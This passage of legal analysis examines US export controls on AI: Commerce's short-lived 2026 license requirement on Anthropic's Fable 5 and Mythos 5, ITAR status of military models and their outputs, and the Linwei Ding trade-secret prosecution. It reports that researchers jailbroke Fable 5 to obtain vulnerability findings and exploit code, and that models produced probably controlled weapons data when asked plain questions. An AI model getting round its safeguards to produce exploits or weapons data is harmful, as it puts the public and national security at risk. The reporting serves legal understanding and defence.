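While the unenforced weights control was still in the regulations, Commerce restricted two AI models without using it. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a license to export Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any country, or to release either model to a foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

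Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work.

### Eighteen days

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented an Anthropic customer that sued over the letter, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

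The letter used the EAR's definition of a foreign person, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, although Anthropic and the press wrote of "foreign nationals". Under that definition, the letter did not affect engineers with green cards.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted part of the restriction. His new letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees were formally allowed to use Mythos 5 but not Fable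 5, the version with more safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which said that exports, explicitly including deemed exports, no longer needed a license. The public got Fable 5 back the next day.

The withdrawal was conditional on Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick did not say how Commerce would make that decision, or give Anthropic any right to a hearing or an appeal.

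### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

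David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defense. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". At a House committee hearing in July, a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. Kessler replied that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

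Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company later tested the findings on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

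Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but that this letter did not meet that standard.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that what Amazon's researchers extracted was harmless, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have extracted. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from it. Officials could reasonably worry about a flaw in those safeguards even if the first material extracted through it was trivial.

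It is harder to explain why the government acted only against Anthropic. R Street, a think tank, notes that the government put no similar control on GPT-5.5. The administration was already fighting Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. This does not show that the letter was retaliation, and the quick settlement is some evidence that it wasn't.

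To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic reported that Commerce's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That assessment makes the original ban look somewhat less necessary.

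### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter applies to one exporter, unlike most licensing requirements, which apply to everyone who exports a listed item. BIS tells a company that certain transactions carry an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs a license for them, even if the item isn't on the Commerce Control List. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or ask for public comment first.

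Commerce has often used these letters to stop companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, such letters often precede a public rule. The Anthropic letter was new because it covered every foreign person in the world.

Kessler testified that BIS does not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to agree to an is-informed letter. Commerce can therefore impose a license requirement quickly and on its own. Those departments do review license applications, however, so a company that wants a license has to wait for them. Licensing was never realistic for a public chatbot, since a deemed-export application covers one foreign person at a time and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users.

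### The two authorities Lutnick cited

One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets Commerce require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide license requirement on this ground unprecedented.

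Commerce could defend the worldwide reach by arguing that access is easy to pass on. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore or buy a stolen password in Canada. That is a fair reason to distrust anonymous accounts, but a much weaker one for shutting out a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic has employed for years.

The other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on them, and Congress gave the example of informing a person that a license is required, so Commerce can impose such a control by letter. But the government must first identify the technology as emerging or foundational, through a process that involves several agencies and public comment.

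In a letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through that process and, if not, on what basis it had bypassed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler partly answered them in later testimony, saying that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. That reasonably describes ordinary is-informed letters under the EAR, but it does not explain how Commerce met the conditions in section 4817. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the section 4817 power before.

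### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both authorities apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, she sends text to a server and gets an answer back, but she never receives the weights, the code or any other part of the model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as stretching laws on the transfer of technology to cover mere use.

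Commerce had taken the opposite view for years in its advisory opinions on remote use of software. Those opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website in June 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule also did not restrict access to hosted models.

The definition of "release" also counts against the letter. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. A person can use Fable 5 extensively without learning how Anthropic built it.

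Advisory opinions are not strong authority, because Commerce writes them to answer particular questions and can change its position. These three were also about ordinary software. But a defendant who had relied on them, or who had read the 2025 rule, would have a good argument that she did not act willfully.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that Commerce could regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending in December. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a legislative judgment that Commerce needs more authority to do this. That is a fair reading, but the evidence for it is limited because only one chamber has passed the bill, and legislators sometimes vote for a bill to remove a doubt rather than because they think existing law is inadequate.

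Commerce's chip rules are perhaps better evidence of how it treats remote access. In a January 2026 rule, BIS dealt with remote access through conditions on chip licenses. Buyers had to screen remote users, and applicants had to list those in China, Russia and several other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule that repealed the weights control requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. In both rules, Commerce controlled remote access by controlling the chips, and it did not claim that renting out a computer is itself an export, even in November, five months after the letter to Anthropic.

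### The best case for Commerce

The letter's legal basis is strongest if it covers the weights. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The EAR list "models" among the forms that technology can take, although Mayer Brown notes that this wording dates from 1996 or earlier and was not written with AI in mind.

For ordinary users, Commerce could argue that the model's answers are technology. If Fable 5 explains to a user how to build a hacking tool that the EAR control, it has released technology to that user. This argument works for particular answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build.

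Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If enough answers let a rival copy much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the model itself. The Harvard Law Review replies that programmers can reverse-engineer object code in a similar way, and the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. The distillation argument would be reasonable against a foreign lab sending millions of queries, but it does little to justify cutting off someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

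The last argument is precautionary. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds the government's case persuasive because dangerous technology spreads quickly, so it makes sense to stop access first and argue about the details later. This explains why officials would want the power, but it does not show that Congress gave it to them.

On the whole, Commerce had good authority to restrict the weights but poor authority to restrict chat access, and the letter may not have restricted chat access anyway. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept both models running and only barred foreign staff from accessing the weights.

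But Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and a company with 90 minutes to respond was never likely to test that theory.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government over the letter in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It is an American company that builds software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company said that it had lost the tool at the center of its development work, Fable 5, and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

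MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the letter went beyond what ECRA allows. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from restrictions under the sanctions laws. The ECRA claim was probably more important, because the statute exempts Commerce from most ordinary judicial review and a challenger has a better chance if it can show that the department acted outside its powers.

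The court never ruled on this because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion's lawyer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Commerce has published no rule on access to models since then. No second letter of this kind had surfaced by early December 2026, but these letters are private, so there may be others. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the model capabilities that concern it, using ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Every developer could then tell whether the controls applied to its models.

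The government has also got what it wanted without sending letters. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June invites developers to share new models with officials up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any mandatory licensing. That arrangement is hard to call entirely voluntary, because when Kessler was asked what would happen if a company declined, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

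### Whom the letter bound

Section 744.22(b) lets Commerce either inform particular persons that they need a license or change the regulations for everyone. Lutnick used the first option and informed Anthropic, so an engineer at OpenAI had no new duty on the morning of 13 June, even if she worked on a model just as good at hacking.

The letter created no new license requirement for answers that Anthropic's customers got from the models. R Street points out that nothing in the letter stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the reply to a foreigner. The reply would need a license only if it contained technology controlled for some other reason.

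Anthropic's employees were in a different position, because a company can only release a model through its staff. If an American engineer there had set up a foreign colleague's access to Mythos 5 on 15 June, and access counts as a release, Anthropic would have made an unlicensed release through her. ECRA also punishes people who cause or aid a violation or conspire to commit one, so she could be liable even though Lutnick addressed the letter to her employer.

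The answer is less clear for an employee who acted against the company's instructions, for example by secretly copying the weights for a foreign friend. Her lawyer could argue that Commerce had never informed her of the requirement, and that Anthropic was not the exporter, since it had tried to stop her. Prosecutors would reply that she knew about the requirement and worked for the company Commerce had informed. The EAR do not clearly settle this, and no court appears to have decided it.

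The letter plainly made willfulness easier for prosecutors to prove. Suppose the engineer had read an internal memo about the letter and then gave the Mythos 5 weights to an Indian colleague on a work visa so that he could help repair the safeguards. Under *Burden*, prosecutors must show that she knew this unlicensed release was unlawful. That would not be difficult, because the memo named the model and the people who could not have it. Pulungan, the riflescope buyer, had no such notice. The engineer's good intentions might persuade a prosecutor not to charge her, but they are not a defense. She would not have needed a license if she had waited until 26 June.

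She would have a better case if she had only let him type questions into her laptop. Her lawyer could argue that using a model is not an export. Even if the court disagreed, the jury would have to acquit her if it thought she might honestly have believed the access was lawful. Legal experts were publicly making the same argument as her lawyer within days of the letter. But if Anthropic had told her in writing that foreign colleagues could not use the model, a jury might conclude that she had found that argument only after giving him access.

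As with the repealed weights control, prosecutors can still charge violations from before the withdrawal, in this case until June 2031. They seem unlikely to do so over an 18-day restriction that Commerce abandoned.

### After the letter reached the press

Reuters saw a copy of the letter on 15 June, and Bloomberg published it the next day. Until then, outsiders had only Anthropic's description of it.

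Publication did not turn the letter into a rule for the public, because reading a notice addressed to Anthropic is not the same as receiving one from Commerce. But it made it harder for people to claim that they did not know about the license requirement. If a contractor helped an Anthropic employee send the weights abroad on 17 June, prosecutors could use the news coverage as evidence that he knew a license was necessary, though they would still have to prove that he had seen it. Publication also helped potential defendants, because their lawyers could read the letter and find its weaknesses.

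Giving the letter to a reporter, even a foreign one, was almost certainly not an export offense. The letter described what Anthropic could not do with its models and contained nothing about how to build or run them, so it was not "technology". Companies sometimes announce these letters. Nvidia told investors in 2022 about new license requirements for its chips, and Anthropic disclosed its own letter within hours. An employee who leaked one might still breach her confidentiality agreement, and a government official who did so might break other rules.

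If officials had enclosed a technical report on how to defeat the safeguards, an employee would need to consider that report separately from the letter before sharing it.

### Technology control plans

Anthropic cut off its foreign staff along with the public. Companies that work with controlled technology usually try to avoid such an all-or-nothing choice by writing a technology control plan, which sets internal rules on who may see what. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have used these plans for decades. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation.

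A chip factory's plan might keep certain drawings in a locked folder and record who opens it. An AI lab needs more than that, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. An unreleased model often has fewer safeguards than the public version, so a foreign researcher testing whether it can help design a biological weapon might receive controlled technology in its answer. The test itself might then be a deemed export. Just Security therefore recommends that labs record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

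They also suggest matching the checks to the job. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government blacklists. People who use unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests would also face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who can move the weights or switch off safeguards would go through vetting closer to that for a security clearance.

Breaking the company's plan is not in itself a crime, since the plan may be stricter than the law. But a signed plan is useful evidence of what an employee knew, as Roth's subcontract was at his trial. The plan can also protect the employee. If it allows a colleague to see a file because the compliance office made a mistake, the company may owe a civil penalty, but it would be very hard to show that an employee who followed the plan acted willfully.

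Some employees will still need a license for part of their work. The lab must send BIS the employee's resume and keep the employee away from the controlled material while the application is pending. Intevac, the California company that Commerce fined in 2014, had not cut off its Russian engineer's access while his application was pending.

### The dispute over foreign staff

Before June, administration officials had considered simply banning foreign employees from using the most advanced models at American labs. They dropped the ban from the 2 June executive order after the industry objected, according to reporting that Just Security cites. The letter to Anthropic briefly imposed much the same ban at one company. Yet in a memorandum a week before the letter, the president had told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to help AI companies protect their models, including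 by helping them vet staff. Help with vetting would make little sense if foreign employees were about to lose their access.

The argument for a ban is that one person with access to the weights can give away a model that was very expensive to train, and that China recruits AI researchers aggressively. The argument against it is that American labs depend on foreigners. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security. Rozenshtein adds that a ban might exclude the people who could fix the flaw that worried the government.

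Citizenship is also a poor predictor of who will break the rules. John Reece Roth and Chi Mak were both American citizens, so a ban on foreign staff would not have stopped either.

Vetting individuals seems better, but California, where most of the big labs are, restricts it. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate a worker must generally tell her what it is looking into, get her written permission and let her ask for the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security proposes that the government do the sensitive checks and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state's rules for a few jobs. Either change would make vetting easier, but an engineer could then lose her access, and perhaps her career, because of a mistake in a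 file she is not allowed to see.

A Chinese researcher who passed every check would still face another obstacle if a model's answers contained military technical data. The State Department's policy is to refuse ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals, and a lab can't always predict whether an answer will fall under ITAR or the EAR. The lab may have to keep her out of tests designed to make a model produce information about weapons, though she could still do other work on the model.

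## AI models and data for weapons systems under ITAR

Most AI models fall under the Commerce Department's rules, but a model built for a weapon falls under the State Department's. Sharing it with a foreign colleague requires State's approval or an exemption, regardless of the colleague's country. The Munitions List has no entry for AI models as a class. Its entries describe what an item does or what its makers designed it for, so the same kind of neural network can be a military item in one product but not in another.

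### How the list reaches a model

A few entries in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* name software directly. They include:

- software and databases that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management or the effects of weapons;
- software specially designed for intelligence work that analyzes radio and other electromagnetic signals;
- military or intelligence software for breaking codes;
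- software for designing aircraft, ships and vehicles that are hard to detect.

The simulation entry is worryingly broad. Most entries of this kind are limited to "specially designed" items, but this one depends only on what the software can be used for. A good commercial chatbot can simulate a tank battle on request. The wording does not rule out treating every chatbot as a munition, though the State Department surely does not interpret it that way.

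The list covers most military models less directly. It includes many weapons and sensors, and each category also covers technical data "directly related" to the items in it. Technical data includes software, so a model can be controlled because it runs something on the list. Several listed items now usually depend on AI, including drones that fly in swarms and coordinate their targeting, flight controls that react to threats without a pilot, and cameras that automatically identify military targets.

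ITAR does not define "directly related". The phrase plainly covers a model that steers a missile, but not the spell checker that the missile's designers used. A model that predicts when a fighter jet's engine will need repair is harder to classify, though the U.S. Munitions List includes engine monitoring systems specially designed for military engines.

The State Department has not said publicly whether it regards model weights as software or as information. The Commerce Department classified them as technology when it created export control classification 4E091. The distinction matters less under ITAR because both software and information can be technical data, so the weights of a model that selects a drone's targets would qualify either way.

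### Selling a general model to the military

A model does not become a defense article because the Pentagon buys it, and a weapon sold to a civilian is still covered by ITAR. If an Air Force office uses a commercial chatbot to summarize contracts or compare possible targets, the status of the model's weights does not change, although the prompts and answers about targets might well be controlled, or even classified.

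The ITAR analysis changes when a developer adapts a model to a weapon. Software can count as "specially designed" if development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for a controlled function, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. The definition excludes general-purpose software and software developed for both military and civilian products, but a company needs documents from the time of development to support these exclusions. For example, an early email describing a vision model as "for crop surveys and base security" could later be important evidence that the model was developed for both uses.

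Research contracts are a less obvious risk. The list covers several kinds of developmental equipment, including electronic systems and infrared imaging systems, simply because the Defense Department paid for them. A project is excluded if the contract identifies it as being for both civil and military applications, if it is already in production, or if State has ruled that it belongs under the EAR. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million for OpenAI to build AI prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" seems to mean the Pentagon's own office work, so that phrase would not obviously satisfy the civil-use exclusion, though the contract may include wording that the announcement left out. It is also debatable whether a model on its own is an "electronic system".

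### Asking State to decide

A company that is unsure whether ITAR covers its model can file a commodity jurisdiction request on Form DS-4076. The State Department decides case by case after consulting the Defense and Commerce departments. It considers the product's form and fit, what the product does and how well, and the history of its design, development and use, under eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*. A lab would therefore have to explain who asked for the model, what the lab trained it on and who else could use it.

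The applicant can appeal to a deputy assistant secretary of state, who has 30 days to answer, and then to an assistant secretary. The State Department could use its power over unlisted items to put a very capable general-purpose model under ITAR without first rewriting the list.

An individual engineer could in theory request a ruling, since nobody has to register with State before filing, but she would struggle to supply the design history without her employer's help. If State ruled that ITAR did not apply, she would still have to check the EAR. A ruling that ITAR did apply would mean she needed a license, and it would be very hard for her to claim later that she did not know ITAR applied.

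### A drone that picks its targets

Suppose an American lab has a general model that understands images, trained mostly on public web pages. A defense contractor building an armed drone gives the lab infrared video from the drone's camera and notes on how the camera works, all controlled under ITAR. The lab fine-tunes the model on this material so that the drone can find armored vehicles and pass their positions to its weapons. The U.S. Munitions List covers both the armed drone and the system that aims its weapons.

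The base weights stay outside ITAR because the lab developed them for general use before anyone proposed using them in a drone. Putting a copy into a weapon does not change the status of the other copies. The weights are subject to the EAR unless the lab has published them, but since the repeal of 4E091 most exports of them need no license.

The tuned weights are technical data because the lab made them to run a targeting system. The fact that the lab was still testing them on a commercial drone would not help, since Roth made a similar argument about commercial aircraft and lost. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file that changes how the base model behaves. While the two files are separate, only the add-on is controlled. If the lab merges them, it should treat the whole merged file as controlled, because ITAR continues to cover a defense article after someone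 incorporates it into something else.

Each kind of training data has to be assessed separately. Video from a military camera is not always technical data, but it qualifies if it reveals how the camera performs or contains what someone would need to develop the targeting system. The example assumes that the contractor's video is controlled. The contractor's markings are evidence of this, though companies sometimes mark everything to be safe. Ordinary photographs of tanks from the web do not become technical data just because they are stored with controlled video. The labels that the lab's staff added to the controlled video to mark each vehicle's location and type probably are technical data, since the targeting system is trained on them.

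The lab also writes a test report. If it gives the error rate for each type of vehicle at each distance and explains which changes reduced the errors, it contains information required for testing and modifying the targeting system, so it is technical data. A one-page summary saying that the model missed its accuracy target is closer to a general description, which ITAR does not control. A sentence such as "the model can't detect vehicles under wet camouflage netting" is a harder case. It would help an enemy defeat the weapon, but the criterion for technical data is whether the information is required to design, build, test or modify the weapon. A prosecutor would reasonably argue that engineers need to know about a flaw to fix it, so the engineer should treat the sentence as controlled. The government might also classify it.

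Finally, an engineer describes a failure aloud to an Indian colleague in the lab's San Francisco office. If she says only that the drone misidentified an ambulance as a missile launcher and that management ignored the error, she has probably released no technical data. If she also explains how the model confuses the two vehicles' heat patterns and how to retrain it, she has probably released technical data. If she is teaching him to repair the targeting system, she may also be providing a defense service.

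### Helping a foreigner with a weapon

A defense service can be a crime even if no controlled information is shared. eCFR's *Defense service* lists three kinds: helping a foreign person to design, develop, make, test, repair or use a defense article; giving a foreign person technical data; and training foreign forces. The description of the first kind does not mention technical data, and Section 124.1 of ITAR requires the State Department's approval even if all the information the American relies on is in the public domain.

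Suppose an AI engineer spends a weekend helping a Turkish company improve the targeting on its armed drone. She needs a license or an exemption because she is helping a foreign company develop a weapon, even if she uses only published papers and open-source code. She also has to register with the State Department, because providing even one defense service counts as being in the business of providing them. The rule makes some sense, because published techniques are often useless to people who can't get them working, and an experienced engineer can save them months.

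The list is even more explicit about rocket launches. Helping a foreign person analyze why a launch failed is a defense service, regardless of who built the rocket or "whether technical data is used." An engineer who trained a model on public footage of a rocket exploding, and then told the rocket's foreign owner what went wrong, would need approval.

The first kind of service still requires help with a defense article. A lecture on object detection does not become a defense service just because someone from a drone company attends, and the Justice Department's old opinions on ITAR drew much the same distinction between a lecturer and an adviser to a foreign firm. An engineer who answers a stranger's question on a coding forum, suspecting that the stranger works on missiles, falls between these cases, and ITAR does not set a minimum amount of assistance.

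She might argue that explaining published work is protected speech. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 Supreme Court case, makes that argument harder. The Court accepted that teaching designated terrorist groups how to use international law peacefully was speech, but upheld a ban on it, partly because the ban covered only help given in coordination with those groups. The Turkish company is not a terrorist group, and the Court limited its ruling to the facts of that case. But the reasoning applies much better to helping a particular foreign weapons maker than to giving a public lecture.

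Her better defense would usually be that she did not act willfully. Many engineers who know that they should not send a secret drawing abroad would not guess that they need a license to explain a published paper.

The third kind of service, training foreign forces, includes "military advice" and instruction through media of all kinds. If an American company's model tells a foreign army officer how to defend a bridge, the company has arguably given him military advice. State probably didn't have this in mind, but an AI company that signs a contract with a foreign army should ask whether the rule also covers chatbots.

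### When a model produces technical data

A public chatbot can also give technical data to anyone who asks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by researchers at the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who had worked on jurisdiction rulings for the State Department. They asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of the Munitions List, using only plain questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that was probably ITAR-controlled in at least one category.

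They did not build a way to check whether the answers were right, and they kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone misuse the result. Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the leaks were. But they used models available in 2025, and later models can presumably do more.

Much of what a model writes repeats public information, which ITAR does not control. However, a model can also combine scattered facts into a working design that nobody has published. Sending an answer to one user does not count as publishing it. Even an answer copied from a blog may not qualify as public domain under ITAR.

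It is unclear who exports the data when a user in China gets such an answer from an American model. The EAR define the exporter as the person with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". ITAR uses the term but does not define it. The Law Reform Institute's researchers argue that the exporter is the company that built and runs the model. The user is the recipient, and only the company can screen users, add filters or switch the model off. The company could owe a civil penalty even if the user tricked the model.

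That is probably the best reading, but there is a reasonable argument against it. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that a firm renting out computing power was not the exporter of the data its customers produced with it. An AI company could argue that it too supplies a tool. The comparison is weaker when the model produces guidance equations from one vague sentence by the user. Commerce's letter to Anthropic treated access to a model as an export in itself, a position Mayer Brown calls novel. The State Department has not publicly adopted that position.

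If the company is the exporter, it can't easily comply. It would have to classify each answer in seconds, a task that can take an expert hours, and it often doesn't know a user's nationality. It could block every question about aerospace or radar, but that would make the model useless to many students and engineers.

Criminal charges against an employee would be much harder to bring, because nobody at the company chose to send that answer to that user. The risk grows once someone at the company knows the model is giving such answers. Suppose a tester reports that a model gives usable missile-guidance designs to anyone who asks, the company's lawyer warns that this violates ITAR, and a manager keeps the model running abroad anyway. Prosecutors could try to prove that the manager acted willfully, though she could argue that the law was unsettled and that she honestly disagreed with the lawyer.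 The tester may also face some risk, because the transcripts attached to her report may themselves be technical data.

An American in Ohio who gets controlled technical data in a model's answer does not export anything by reading it. If she emails the answer to a friend in Brazil, she is the exporter, even though the model wrote it.

### Does controlled training data make the weights controlled?

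Lawyers still ask whether a model can itself be a defense article, which JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* treats as a recurring question. The drone's tuned weights qualify because of their function, regardless of the training data. The question is harder for a general model inadvertently trained on some controlled documents, for example because a contractor had left missile drawings on an open server and the lab's web crawler collected them.

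The best argument for controlling the weights is that they may still contain the drawings. Researchers have got language models to repeat passages of their training data word for word. ITAR's definition of a defense article, reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data". The drafters meant physical models, but "other items" could include the weights of an AI model that reproduces a missile drawing on request. A prosecutor could also argue that the drawings remain controlled after someone incorporates them into another item.

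There are three arguments against treating a model as controlled just because it was trained on technical data. First, many categories of the U.S. Munitions List cover any part or system that "is being developed using classified information", whatever it does, but have no matching rule for unclassified technical data. This suggests that using unclassified technical data in development is not enough by itself. Second, training usually leaves only faint statistical traces of any one document. Third, if a single drawing were enough, a lab could turn its main product into a munition by accident and never find out.

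Weights trained on controlled data should be treated like that data if someone can recover it from them with reasonable effort, because sending the weights abroad is then little different from sending the data. Otherwise, the weights should keep the status that their function gives them. No court or agency appears to have adopted this test. A drawback is that a file that seems safe today could become controlled when someone invents a better way to extract its training data.

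### What State has published

State has revised the Munitions List since January 2025 without settling any of this. An interim rule that month made targeted changes across the list, and a follow-up rule took effect on 15 September 2025 with a new exemption for some work on underwater drones. The list now covers uncrewed submersibles of more than 3,000 pounds that can run for over 24 hours without a human, whatever software they use. It also treats a ground vehicle the same whether a person drives it, a person steers it remotely or a computer drives it. In August 2026 State asked for comments on equipment that protects aircraft from attack.

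State does not appear to have issued guidance on AI models, their training data or their answers by early December 2026. In 2024 it proposed extending the rules on defense services to more kinds of help for foreign armies and intelligence agencies, but the definition had not changed by June 2026. Anyone may ask State for an advisory opinion on what ITAR requires. The opinion does not authorize an export, but it would be very hard to convict an engineer of acting willfully if she had described her plans accurately and received a reassuring answer.

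## The Google engineer convicted under trade-secret law

Roth and Chi Mak faced export charges for sharing military research. Prosecutors instead used trade-secret law to charge a Google engineer who copied designs for AI supercomputers and planned a company in China based on them.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen living in Newark, California, joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that helped graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently in the data centers where Google trains its AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential documents about those systems.

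### What he copied

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he took the documents. From May 2022 to May 2023, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google logged file transfers but did not discover these uploads until the end of 2023. The government's final count was 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

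Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Several covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the software that runs them. Others covered its GPU systems and a custom networking card that moves data quickly between machines. None covered model weights. A rival could learn from these documents how to link thousands of chips into a machine for training large models, but it would still have to train the models itself.

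Three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding spent that winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company. He circulated a Zhisuan document that described the company's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

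In early December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work. When Google noticed a new batch of uploads, Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before the flight.

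### The espionage counts

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Economic espionage is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an organization or agent working for one.

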